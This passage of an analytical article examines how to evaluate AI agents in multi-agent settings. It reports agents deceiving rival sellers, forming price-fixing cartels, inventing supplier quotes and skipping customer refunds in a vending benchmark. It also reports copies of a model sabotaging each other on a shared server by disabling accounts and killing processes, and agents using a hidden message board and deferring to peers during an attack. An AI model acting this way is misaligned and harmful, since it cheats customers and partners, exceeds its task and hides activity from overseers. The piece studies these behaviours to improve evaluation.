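The deceiver is better for buyers than the loyal cartel member. It is worse for them than the honest competitor because its false promise persuades the rival to hold back a unit. Compared with refusing to collude, deceiving raises the agent's payoff by 4 and lowers everyone's combined gain by 4.5.

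The usual score for either game doesn't distinguish the deceiver from the honest competitor. Both bring 4 units, so both count as defectors when scored on the Prisoner's dilemma and as well-behaved when scored on competitive conduct. Yet only the honest competitor turns down a more profitable option for one that serves collective welfare. An evaluator can tell them apart by recording each agent's reply to the offer as well as its output.

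Keeping the promise would also have been irresponsible, because it meant overcharging buyers. The deceiver was at fault for making the promise. An agent that regrets joining a cartel can announce that it is leaving and then compete. Secretly breaking the agreement probably wouldn't remove the legal problem of having made it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

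The habit of deceiving other sellers harms people with legitimate business too. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. Broken promises may still benefit future buyers by making sellers less willing to trust the next offer.

### Refunds and final balances

Refunds test concern for buyers more directly than prices do, because a refund benefits a customer at the agent's expense and the customer has no way to retaliate. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 and Sol refunded $655, according to TechRepublic. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. The totals also depend on how many customers asked for refunds, so they are an imperfect measure of each agent's willingness to give them.

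So the agent that had tricked its rivals over one cent was much better than the other agent at repaying customers. A single score for cooperativeness would hide this difference.

Sol paid refunds and still won, finishing with about $7,400, against about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. TechFeed places Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 in the solo benchmark, where there were no rivals to deceive. Some reports attribute that record to the competitive runs, which gives the impression that Opus 5's conduct made it the most successful competitor.

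Fable 5, the only model to start cartels in its round, finished behind both of its competitors. If collusion and deceit aren't profitable in this market, an agent that avoids them may simply be better at business. To test for responsibility, the designers would have to make misconduct profitable and ensure that the agent knew it.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments by Anthropic on Anthropic's models. In one, three to eight agents with identical wholesale prices competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

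Anthropic says that the agents still colluded after it removed all direct communication, and its evidence is that they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. This evidence is weaker, because sellers with the same costs would also match prices under full competition, where prices fall to about cost. Identical prices suggest collusion only if they stay well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report the prices.

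In another experiment, agents that could communicate played a repeated Prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. An evaluator who saw only this result might have expected the same developer's models to compete fiercely as sellers.

Anthropic attributes both results to conformity, the tendency of copies of a model to act alike in similar situations. In a programming experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of the code the same name. Conformity makes it hard to predict a group's behaviour from an individual's score. Suppose a model defects in 10 percent of rounds. If eight copies choose independently, all eight will defect in about one round in 100 million, but if they always make the same choice, all eight will defect in one round in ten.

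### Sabotage on a shared server

The most realistic of these experiments was not presented to the agents as a game. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

With every model tested, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent had first locked the others out. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages,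 and the losers gave up their original instructions. In one case, the winner had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

These results suggest that a model's average cooperation rate in games may not predict how well it cooperates in use. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of any model in Affonso's repeated games, but it was among the worst at sharing a server with its own copies. The comparison is imperfect because no outcome on the server could satisfy all three agents' instructions. The agents could still reach a truce, though, and the other models did so more often.

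The like-for-like rule that Opus 4.6 seemed to follow in those games fits the sabotage better. An agent that retaliates so readily will escalate if it mistakes a colleague's ordinary work for an attack. Anthropic's explanation, that the older models failed to consider the other agents' goals, is compatible with this. Both explanations were proposed after the sabotage had been observed. A fair test of the small games would use their results to predict what happens on the server before anyone runs the experiment.

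### How long a result stays valid

Even an accurate prediction may apply only to one version of a model. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced its models' misconduct in the vending market to business-specific training and to training meant to help them resist hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the misconduct reportedly disappeared, although Andon Labs still found some price-fixing. Less than two weeks after publishing that finding, Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 lied to suppliers and started cartels, as earlier models had.

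Training agents to work together has its own risks. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board and shared ways of breaking in, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another. A test that measured only how well the agents cooperated would have counted that deference in their favour.
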